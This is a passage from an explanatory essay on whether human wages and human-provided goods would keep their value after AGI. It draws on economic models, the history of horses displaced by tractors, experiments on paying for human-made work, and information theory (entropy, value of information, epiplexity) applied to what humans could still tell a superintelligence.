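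Workers also start well above subsistence. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that average returns to labour grew to about 20 times subsistence needs in the industrial age. If that income fell to an eighth, a worker would still earn two and a half times what they needed. With land's share at 30%, the workforce would have to grow about 22,000-fold to push wages below subsistence, though a smaller increase would be enough if food became more expensive relative to other goods.

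Trammell sorts the possibilities by two questions. One is whether machines replace people perfectly or still make them somewhat more productive. The other is what happens to output when labour and capital both double. If machines become abundant and no new technology specifically helps workers, wages move as follows:

| If labour and capital double, output | Perfect replacement | Some help to workers |
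|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Fall | Could go either way |
| Exactly doubles | Could go either way | Rise |
| More than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Barnett's argument belongs in the top left. He commented on the post that these conditions were almost exactly his own, so any disagreement between the two is mainly about how likely the conditions are.

Wages can also fall when land is not scarce. Trammell gives another example, in which output does exactly double, but capital can either equip human workers or produce things without them. As production without workers improves, investors move their money there and people are left with fewer tools. If a third of income goes to capital where people work, and machines that need no people became 100 times as productive, wages would fall to a tenth of their earlier level, unless the tools that people use also improved.

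### Who would buy the output?

Critics of Barnett's essay have asked how an economy could keep producing if most people were too poor to buy anything. In the example, landowners and machine owners receive more than 99.9% of income, so they are the customers. They can buy goods for themselves or invest in more machines, and neither requires anyone to earn a living wage.

Others find mass starvation amid such wealth absurd, and Barnett does not predict it. His essay is about wages. He expects that people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity, though he doesn't rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

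Tools have raised wages for two centuries, which is a good reason to expect AI to raise them too while it still needs people to direct it. Power looms put weavers out of work, but factories still needed people to run the looms, and they sold more cloth because it was cheaper. Calling AI capital instead of labour doesn't show that wages would still benefit once AI no longer needs people, because in Trammell's example the machines are capital and wages still fall.

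Some of these critics expect people to move into management, first running teams of AI agents, then companies, and finally sitting on the boards that set the agents' goals. That could keep many people well paid during a long transition. But an AGI could, by definition, manage too, and a person who kept a board seat only because they owned the company would be living more on its profits than on the value of their work.

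### What happened to horses

One of Tabarrok's readers asked why the number of horses fell if comparative advantage protects the weaker party. The horse counts below are from the US census, as given in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, and the tractor figures are from *Reshaping the Landscape* by Olmstead and Rhode (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
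| 1840 | 4.3 million | – |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | – |
| 1900 | 21.6 million | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 97% |

The number of horses rose almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920, even as railways took over long-distance transport. The number on farms then fell by 88% in four decades. The decline was even faster off farms, from about 3.45 million horses in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Someone who looked only at the 80 years of growth could have concluded that machines were good for horses.

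Tractors replaced horses on farms slowly because early models could plough but could not work among growing crops. The first general-purpose tractor that could do this work appeared in 1924. In 1940, 19% of farms had both tractors and draft animals, and more than half still had animals and no tractor.

A horse also has something like a subsistence wage. Feeding one took the crops from about three acres a year, as well as pasture and the farmer's time. As tractors replaced horses and mules, the cropland used to feed the animals fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. The freed land almost certainly lowered crop prices, so feed probably became cheaper, but not by enough to keep farmers using horses. By 1944, tractors were also saving farmers about 760 million hours a year of animal care. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study in the American South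 which found that using tractors instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

In his follow-up, *What About the Horses?*, Tabarrok argued that engines were better than horses by roughly the same factor at everything, which left horses with no comparative advantage. AI, he argued, might be a thousand times better than people at programming but only twice as good at economics, so there would be more to gain from working together. But horses and early tractors did have different strengths, and many farms used both for years. Buyers also need only a cheaper way to get the job done, not a perfect replacement. If machines were cheap enough, builders could keep making more of them until the price of even the work in which people had an advantage fell below what a person needs to live.

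He also argued that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People are far more adaptable than horses, and an AI that invented better tools could make them much more productive. But horses also benefited from equipment that people built for them, such as mowers and planters, until farmers stopped investing in it. Csorba estimates that farms had about 2.6 million horse-drawn mowers in 1941 and 355,000 in 1956, while tractor-drawn mowers rose from 314,000 to 2.1 million. This resembles Trammell's case in which investors put their money into machines that don't need people.

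Ownership is a much clearer difference between people and horses. Tabarrok expects people to own the AIs and to spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make. Horses owned none of the land that fed them, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. Many people own land, homes or stocks, and can vote for a share of what others own. This is a strong reason to doubt that people would disappear as farm horses did, but a weaker reason to expect good wages, because dividends and pensions would support people whether or not anyone wanted their work.

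The horse population eventually recovered a little. Olmstead and Rhode report about 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999. Almost all were kept for recreation, by owners who wanted a horse specifically, so tractors could not replace them.

### When each side would be right

Tabarrok's literal claim, that labour would not become worthless, holds as long as machines are scarce enough to have other valuable uses. A living wage is harder to guarantee, though it would be safer if machines could never take over some essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human work could last even with unlimited compute if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate. If compute stopped growing, it could be enough for such a task to be very expensive to automate.

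In the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines have not yet mastered. If human abilities have a limit and machines pass it, wages collapse, and scarce resources may make the fall worse. Trammell disputes how far wages would fall, because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's economy to full automation.

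The machines' productivity also matters. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them. Similarly, in Tabarrok's worst case, fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence would take many jobs without making society much richer.

If machines can do everything and land is fixed, wages depend on whether productivity grows fast enough to offset the growing number of machines. In the example with a 30% land share, if the machine workforce grew by 10% a year, productivity would have to grow by about 3% a year to keep wages level. With a 5% land share, about 0.5% would be enough.

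Without any such progress, a person who started at 20 times subsistence would fall below it after about 105 years with the 30% share, or after more than 600 years with the 5% share. Many people are much closer to subsistence. With the 30% share, someone earning twice what they need to survive would fall below it in about 24 years.

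## Goods that people want from other people

Buyers sometimes care who does the work, which the wage calculations so far don't account for. Spectators line the streets to watch people run marathons, even though a motorcycle can cover the course faster. This preference for human work is the strongest economic objection to premise 2, the claim that work a machine can do is worth nothing when a human does it. The premise is false as a universal rule, because people already pay to watch humans do things that machines do better. It's less clear how many people could earn a living that way.

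### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses "relational sector" to mean goods and services that people value partly because a human makes or provides them. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and guides, as well as artists and tailors. Imas said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*) that only part of a job has to be relational. Software might fill in a doctor's insurance forms and choose the treatment, and patients might still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

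People buy human work either because machines can't do it as well or because they want a human to do it, and only the second reason would remain after AGI. Families hire nurses mostly because no machine can yet lift, wash and watch over a patient. To find out whether nursing is relational, meaning that families value having a human do it, we would have to know what they would pay for a human nurse if a robot did all of that equally well.

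Sport is the clearest case of a good that people want from other people. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because human struggle, achievement and connection make sport worth watching. Chess programs already play far better than any grandmaster, yet people still spend more on watching humans. The maker of a handmade object is usually absent when the buyer uses it, so its extra value depends on what the buyer believes about its origin. Live performance and care fall between sport and handmade objects, because the person is in the room but may also be providing something that a machine could imitate.

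If listeners insist on a human harpist, Restrepo's limit on her pay disappears, because no amount of compute could replace her.

Imas opens with a weaker example. Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats", and only the notes need a person.

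### How cheap machine goods can raise spending on human ones

Suppose people divide their spending between machine goods and human goods. Economists measure how easily buyers switch between the two with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If machine goods become 1% cheaper relative to human goods, people buy about σ% more of them relative to human goods. The ratio of the quantities therefore varies as (price ratio)^(−σ). Spending is quantity times price, which gives

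machine spending / human spending = constant × (machine price / human price)^(1−σ)

With σ = 0.5, if the relative price of machine goods falls a hundredfold, people buy ten times as many of them per human good. Each has a hundredth of its earlier relative price, so relative spending on machine goods falls to a tenth of its earlier level. With σ = 1.5, people buy a thousand times as many per human good, and relative spending rises tenfold. The last column of the table assumes that human goods start with 10% of all spending.

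| σ | Machine goods per human good | Machine spending relative to human spending | Human goods' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as many | A tenth of what it was | 53% |
| 1 | 100 times as many | Unchanged | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | 10 times what it was | 1% |

So the same fall in prices can make human services most of the economy or almost none of it, depending on σ. Nobody knows σ for goods that don't exist yet, and it could change over time.

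Computing has behaved in both ways. Patel pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell described this as a pessimist's version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. But by mid-2026, renting an H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though far more compute existed, because better AI models meant the chips could be used for more valuable work.

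The formula also leaves out the shift towards services as people get richer, which can happen even when relative prices don't change. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services. In a 2022 survey, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

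The economist Garett Jones has proposed two thought experiments, both quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones*, in which capital's share of income falls to zero, rather than labour's as people usually fear. In the first, capital and labour are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. This is the case σ = 0, where making machine goods a hundred times cheaper cuts relative spending on them a hundredfold. In the second, machines replace people perfectly and become so abundant that they are free, like air.

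The second case should not comfort workers, because nobody would pay a person for what a free machine does equally well. Marginal Revolution calls the argument a reductio, not a prediction, but concludes that it is premature to expect labour's share to fall to or near zero. That seems a fair comment on how little anyone knows about σ, but it isn't evidence that σ is low.

### Trammell on labour as a luxury

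Trammell treats the objection most carefully in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). He first concedes that in every standard model of automation and growth, including those of Acemoglu and Restrepo, Aghion and colleagues, Nordhaus, and Jones and Liu, labour's share of income falls towards zero once automation advances far enough. The reason is essentially Restrepo's, that machines that can do everything will greatly outnumber people. Trammell and Patel assumed full automation in an earlier essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

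He then shows that even a mild taste for what he calls human-intrinsic goods could overturn this result. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine goods they consume and L the amount of human goods. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human goods at most 1. Nobody needs human goods to live well. But there are only so many people to provide them, so L stays fixed while K grows. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, and with L fixed at 1 the shares work out as follows:

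| Machine goods per person | Satisfaction from one more machine good | Satisfaction from one more human good | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of the next one by far more than half, so total spending on them shrinks. Spending also shrinks whenever the satisfaction that machine goods can give has an upper limit. The dividing line between shrinking and growing spending is a logarithmic function, for which doubling the quantity exactly halves the value of another unit. Spending then stays level, as it does when σ = 1.

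Trammell argues that most economic models miss this possibility because of two simplifications. They treat output as a single good that can be either consumed or turned into new machines at a constant rate. Labour can then keep a large share of income only if it also remains necessary for building machines, which is much less plausible than lasting demand for human singers. Most models also assume that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good, which rules out luxuries by definition.

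Even so, he thinks the models are probably right that labour's share will decline. He expects the taste for human-intrinsic goods to slow the decline but probably not reverse it, though he doesn't estimate how likely a reversal is.

Human attention won't be the only scarce thing. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals will be scarce too. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than the 1.1% people spend on arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Other goods may keep their value however plentiful they become, because buyers want more than their rivals have. If every army doubles its drones, generals will still want more. And a few people may never run out of uses for machines. A utilitarian philanthropist, for example, might spend any amount on creating happy artificial minds.

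Buyers also have limited time, and most human-intrinsic goods require their attention. If the best machine entertainment gave twice as much enjoyment per hour as a human performance, people might skip the performance even if the tickets were free. Trammell compares this to riding horses, which most people would not go back to for daily travel at any price. Similarly, appetite limits how much human cooking people want, stamina limits guided hikes, and space at home limits handmade furniture. The argument about time is weaker for haircuts and nursing, which take up the customer's time whether a human or a machine provides them.

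The argument that new products will draw spending away from goods provided by people has the most historical support. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reason that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will then spend almost everything on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, mainly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, although nobody else could sell it. As people bought more soda, other companies developed new drinks instead of just making more of the old ones. Superintelligent machines would presumably be very good at inventing new products that people want.

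The Mongolian example shows that new products can keep the share of human-intrinsic goods small, but not how large that share would become if providing them were the only work left for people. Until now, people have been needed to make nearly all new goods, so the invention of cars created work for people as well as competition for singers.

### Performers and nurses

Imas thinks the relevant workers are those in education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, rather than singers and ballerinas. He points out that these fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that labour's share may fall and argues only that it will remain substantial, which is a more modest claim than the title of Trammell's essay might suggest. As evidence, he notes that billionaires devote a lot of time and money to handmade clothes, hand-prepared food and the attention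 of other people.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on such things than other people have since the Dark Ages. Society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet ordinary people haven't started to spend like medieval lords. Billionaires today are also choosing only from the goods that exist now, and he expects machines to add many more.

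Neither side's numbers measure the size of the relational sector. The figure of 50 million workers includes people who spend much of their time on tasks that people do only because machines can't, and the figure for the entertainment industry excludes care. Imas says that economists need surveys of what buyers would pay for a service with each part of the job automated, and that these data don't yet exist. Trammell adds that keeping a person for the last tenth of a job may not be worthwhile if that person slows down or spoils the machines' work on the rest.

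The kind of work also determines how many people it could support. Nursing needs many workers because a nurse can comfort only one patient at a time, but a few dozen footballers can entertain a billion viewers. Trammell notes that labour's share of income could stay well above zero because a handful of star entertainers earned so much, while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of the economy. Relational work can support ordinary workers only if it is mostly care, teaching and hospitality.

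### What people pay for a human maker

In a survey that *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay extra for creative work by a human instead of an AI. Many experiments have found that people like a painting less when a label attributes it to a machine. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews this research and cites similar effects for music and news headlines. But people don't spend any money when they answer a survey or rate a work, so these results don't show whether they would actually pay more.

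*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared how readers rated a story with how much money and time they would spend to finish it. The researchers gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half of the readers believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that an AI had. Halfway through the story, the researchers stopped the readers and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending.

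Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, and found it especially less authentic. Yet the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, in how much they would pay, and by less than 2% in how many minutes they would work. Even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for a human author, the label made no significant difference to what they offered. The design may understate the preference for human authors, because people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, and because participants chose in private, where others could not admire them for supporting a human writer.

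Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a market for computer games, with 1,025 participants in three studies. Human designers, including 180 who worked in creative industries, improved a simple game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same agent without testing the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game instead of the simple one. They paid a price drawn at random by a computer, but only if it was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

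In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. They also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', by a smaller margin. This surprised the designers. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs had expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more.

Labeling the games as human- or AI-designed barely changed the result. Across the studies, when the games had no labels, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, compared with 6.0 cents more when they were labeled. The human label was worth about 0.8 cents, which could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real premium of a few cents. Buyers remembered the labels for 92.8% of the games, so they had not overlooked them. Telling them that their money would go to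 the human designer made no difference either.

Imas reports a different result for art. In his experiments with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical prints, and learning that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it but by only 21% if an AI had. (In the June discussion he said that exclusivity made "no difference" for AI prints, which doesn't match the figure in his essay.) He attributes the gap to people seeing anything an AI makes as reproducible, even when only one copy exists. Earlier, he and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to have it.

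These findings are compatible, because a print that exists only once connects its owner to a particular artist in a way that a minute with a stranger's computer game does not. The games' labels, which described the designer as a participant "who worked with an AI", may also have weakened any preference for humans. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down art with an AI label even when the AI had only helped a human artist. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and suggest that buyers might care more about producers they knew.

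So the evidence that people will generally pay more for human-made goods is weak for digital goods and stronger for unique objects. None of these experiments tested nursing, teaching or live sport, which matter most to the argument about jobs. They also involved small sums, and people who will not give up a few cents for a human designer might still insist on having a human with them when they are dying.

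### Imitation, changing tastes and machine owners

A preference for human work does little for workers if buyers can't tell whether a human made it. In the games market, people thought the AI's games had a 59.3% chance of being human-designed, and the human ones 58.2%. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 images in which people generally could not tell human art from AI art, even when they felt strongly that they could. According to *Beauty Is Human*, people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it.

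Fakes could drive honest makers out of business. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a handmade mug and $10 for an identical one made by a machine. If they suspect half the mugs sold as handmade are fakes, they will offer about $20. A potter who needs $25 to cover her time will stop making mugs, which leaves a larger proportion of fakes and lowers the price further. Certificates might prevent this, but somebody would have to watch the potter work to verify them. In-person services are harder to fake, at least until robots can pass for people.

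Tastes may change as well. Trammell expects nearly everyone to prefer driverless taxis eventually, and people might come to prefer AI therapists too. Imas suggests that evolution could favor people who prefer humans, because someone who wants human company is more likely to find a partner and have children. That would take many generations, and Patel points out that it depends on people continuing to reproduce in the usual way.

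A more immediate difficulty is that the money may belong to buyers who don't want human services. Patel described an economy in which people pay each other for coffee and dancing but also buy goods made by machines, while the machines that build factories and do research buy nothing from people. Imas accepted that he had no reason to expect an autonomous AI with its own interests to prefer dealing with humans.

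Human owners could have the same effect if they preferred accumulating wealth to spending it. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta, where it pays for more data centres. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One spends all the earnings on concerts, tutors and handmade furniture, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the second is about 117 times as rich as the first and owns over 99% of their combined wealth, so the second person's tastes determine what most of the economy produces.

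Imas objected that rich industrialists ended up building libraries, and that if people had all the machine goods they wanted, returns on investment would fall and owners would have less reason to save. Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die, and that longer lives or well-designed trusts could remove that limit. Trammell added that fortunes have also shrunk because heirs squandered them.

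In the example with two fortunes, though, the tutors and musicians earn the same amount of money every year, because their customer's spending on them doesn't change. They could live as before unless the richer owner bid up the price of the land and energy they needed.

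## Entropy, information and useful information

Someone whose work nobody would buy might still know things that a machine doesn't. Under premises 3 and 4, however, whatever people say is either predictable to an ASI or noise, and noise is easier to get elsewhere. Together, these premises make up the only-entropy claim, that given what an ASI already knows, anything further from humans is noise or waste. This claim can be stated exactly using information theory, and the exact version is much stronger than the informal one sounds.

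### Surprisal and entropy

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured a message by how improbable it was to its receiver. If the receiver expected it with probability p, then

surprisal = −log₂ p

in bits. One toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a card drawn from a shuffled pack has 5.7 bits. The entropy of a source is its average surprisal over all the messages it might send, weighted by their probabilities.

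A message's surprisal is also the smallest number of bits that can encode it for someone who makes the same predictions, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. Predicting text and compressing it are therefore the same skill. The first stage of training a language model lowers its average surprisal, or loss, on a huge amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a set of ways to use the resulting compressor.

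Most human writing is predictable by this measure. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 105 million, including the program that unpacks them, or 0.84 bits per byte instead of 8. An ASI would presumably do better. But some of the remainder is useful, because it includes the names, dates and measurements that people consult an encyclopedia to find.

Entropy describes a source, while Kolmogorov complexity describes a single string of symbols and is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Most strings have no such shortcut, and fewer than one in a thousand sequences of coin flips can be shortened by ten bits or more. Both measures are therefore highest for pure noise. Among all sources of 1,000-bit messages, a fair coin has the most entropy, and its output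 nearly always has close to the most complexity.

So neither measure can show that something is worth knowing. The post *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence would preserve people because they are too complex to simulate. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, the superintelligence would have to keep computing digits of π. Complexity alone doesn't make human unpredictability valuable, though it might be valuable for some other reason.

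### Three messages

Suppose a person sends a machine three messages. The first is that the 8.15 train left on time, which the machine expected with probability 0.99. The second is the results of a thousand coin flips. The third is which of two sealed boxes contains $1,000. The machine may open only one box and has no idea which to choose.

| Message | Surprisal | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
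| The train left on time | 0.015 bits | Nothing, unless it has plans that depend on the train |
| A thousand coin flips | 1,000 bits | Nothing |
| Which box has the money | 1 bit | $500 |

The machine would win $500 on average without the third message, and wins $1,000 with it. Premise 3 leaves out messages of this kind.

The coin flips are useless only because nothing depends on them. They would be very useful if they were the key to a secret message that the machine had intercepted. For example, the sender might have encrypted a 1,000-bit message by switching every bit for which the coin landed heads. The encrypted text alone gives no clue to the original, but anyone who also has the list of flips can recover all of it. The flips would then be worth as much as the message, even though they are just as random as before.

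### The claim as a formula

Conditional mutual information captures the difference between these cases. Let H be a human message, Y the matter in question and K everything the machine already knows. Then

I(H;Y|K) = uncertainty about Y given K − uncertainty about Y given both K and H

where uncertainty means entropy in bits. The message adds something about Y if I(H;Y|K) is above zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* uses the same quantity (2026) to count how many new bits about its environment an agent acquires in one episode of learning.

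In the boxes example, the answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so I(H;Y|K) is 1 bit. The coin flips add 0 bits because they leave the uncertainty about the boxes unchanged. If the same flips were the key to a secret message whose 1,000 bits were all equally uncertain, they would add 1,000 bits. Repeating a weather forecast that the machine has already seen adds no information about tomorrow's weather, however accurate the forecast is.

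The only-entropy claim now has two parts:

1. I(H;Y|K) = 0 for every Y worth knowing.
2. The entropy of H given K is above zero.

A superintelligence could not fully predict what people would say, but the part it could not predict would not help it with anything that matters.

The claim depends on the words "worth knowing". If Y could be the message itself, I(H;Y|K) would equal the entropy of H given K, which is above zero according to the second part, so the claim would contradict itself. To avoid this, its defenders must hold that what a person says is never worth knowing in its own right. That is false for any machine that has to find out whether a patient consents to an operation, or what a customer wants for dinner. An ASI that didn't care about patients or customers might have no use for their answers, so the claim is partly about what the ASI wants as well as what it knows.

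The first part also covers every human message and every matter worth knowing, so one counterexample would refute it. Statisticians can look for one by testing whether a person's judgement improves a machine's predictions. A more defensible version would say that human messages add too little to justify collecting them.

### Whether the message would change a choice

Decision theory sets a stricter test. The value of information is

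expected payoff when choosing after the message − expected payoff when choosing without it

For the boxes, this is $1,000 − $500 = $500. A message that would not change any choice has no value in this sense, even if it is informative. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely infections and the same antibiotic cures both. A test that tells them apart provides one bit of information about the illness, but the doctor would write the same prescription either way.

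A nearly predictable message can also be valuable. Consider a delivery company whose lorries cross an old bridge. A safe crossing earns $100, an unsafe one costs $5,000, and there is a 1% chance that the bridge has become unsafe. Without information about the bridge, the company sends the lorry and makes 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $5,000 = $49 on average. If a reliable person who lives nearby reports on the bridge first, the company sends the lorry only when the bridge is safe, and makes 0.99 × $100 = $99 on average. Each report is therefore worth $50 on average, although it carries an average of only 0.08 bits and 99 reports in 100 confirm what the company expected.

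A message adds nothing only if the machine can predict it with certainty, whereas Premise 3 assumes this of all predictable messages. An ASI with its own sensors on the bridge would not need to ask the neighbour, but one that was only 99% sure of the answer might still benefit from asking.

An ideal reasoner that can ignore a message without penalty never expects to be worse off for receiving it. So human advice could become a liability, as the announcement of Mostaque's book suggests, only if collecting it took resources or the machine misjudged how far to trust it.

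### Why computing time matters

Under conditional mutual information, everything that follows from what the receiver knows counts as already known, which unfairly helps the only-entropy claim. For example, telling a machine the prime factors of a 600-digit number it knows would add zero bits, because the number determines its factors, even if finding them would have taken the machine a million years. Likewise, any mathematical proof would add zero bits for a machine that knew the axioms.

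Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this by limiting the observer's computing time. They consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average length of the data when encoded using the program's predictions

The first term is the data's epiplexity, which is the structure that the observer can learn, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which is everything that still looks random.

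A 100-bit program that treats a million-bit text as coin flips leaves all million bits to encode. A 50,000-bit program that models spelling and grammar might leave only 400,000. The combined length of the program and the remaining bits is smaller in the second case, so an observer with time to run the longer program finds 50,000 bits of structure and 400,000 bits of noise. An observer without enough time to run it finds 100 bits of structure and a million bits of noise in the same text.

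Encryption is the extreme example, because a cipher can stretch a short secret key into a very long string that looks like coin flips. In Shannon's terms, the string contains no more information than the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the cipher is secure, nearly every bit counts as noise rather than structure to an observer with realistic computing time. Random-looking numbers are therefore very easy to make, which supports premise 4. A short program could replace people if they produced only noise.

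### How to measure epiplexity

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much the networks learn. Their simpler method, prequential coding, measures the area between the loss curve and the final loss by adding up how far the loss on new data is above its final value at each training step. On coin flips the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once and then stays level, so the area is small in both cases. A large area means the network kept learning for a long time. Multiplying the final loss by the size of the dataset gives the time-bounded entropy.

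*Requential Coding* (2026) gives the more rigorous method. A student network trains on examples that a stronger teacher network generates, and the estimate is the number of bits needed to specify those examples to the student. This is typically two to ten times slower than the simpler method, which usually gives figures several times larger. The two methods still mostly rank datasets in the same order by how much structure they have.

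Their clearest experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a whole rule. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
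|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so an observer with unlimited time would find no noise. But the language models could not distinguish rule 30's output from noise. Rule 54 produced a mixture of apparent randomness and patterns that the models could gradually learn, such as shapes that travel along the row and collide.

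In a follow-up with 64 steps of rule 54, models that predicted the last row directly learned more and more structure as their compute increased. But with enough compute, models that worked through the steps in sixteen stages did better. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short rule itself and no longer needed a long list of shapes and collisions.

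Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small images, using 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

The estimates for larger datasets use published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited compute, the estimate is about 11 gigabytes of learnable structure in a trillion tokens of text, or about 3% of the total information. A trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images would contain about 0.6 gigabytes.

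### What an ASI might find in human data

More compute usually reveals more structure and leaves less noise. OpenAI's models show this decrease in noise. Pachocki published the average surprisal of 13 of them on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which had been kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. So nearly a quarter of what GPT-3.5 could not predict in this code was predictable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that average surprisal fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

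The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But a published curve for Anthropic's models also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

An ASI might therefore find structure that people can't see in human data. The pauses in a recorded phone call, which mean nothing to either speaker, might help it detect an illness. This makes premise 3 harder to defend, because an observer that is better at finding structure can dismiss less of the data as noise.

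Readers can even learn things from a text that its author never had to work out. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A model that correctly predicts the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have solved the case from the clues, whereas the author could choose a murderer and then invent the clues.

They tested the idea with 512-symbol sequences made up of eight different symbols. A program generated each sequence from a table showing how likely each symbol was to follow each of the others. The models received the table with part of it missing, followed by the sequence. To predict the sequence well, the models had to use the part of the table they could see and infer the rest from the symbols as they appeared. The models learned to do both, although the generating program had the whole table and never inferred anything. Estimated epiplexity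 was higher when part of the table was missing than when the models had all of it or none.

This gives an ASI a reason to study what people have already written, but a weaker reason to want more of it. Under the scaling law for text, doubling the amount of data increases the learnable structure by about 64%. An ASI would therefore learn about two thirds as much from the second trillion tokens as from the first, and less from each further trillion, though the amount would never reach zero.

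An ASI might also find human ideas too simple to learn anything from. A primary school arithmetic book contains plenty of structure for a six-year-old to learn, but none for a mathematician. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity to account for what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A model can learn a great deal about crises from the simulated prices, but if it is given the simulator's code, it may learn almost nothing more from them. In the same way, an ASI that understood human thinking well enough might learn almost nothing from a new human essay.

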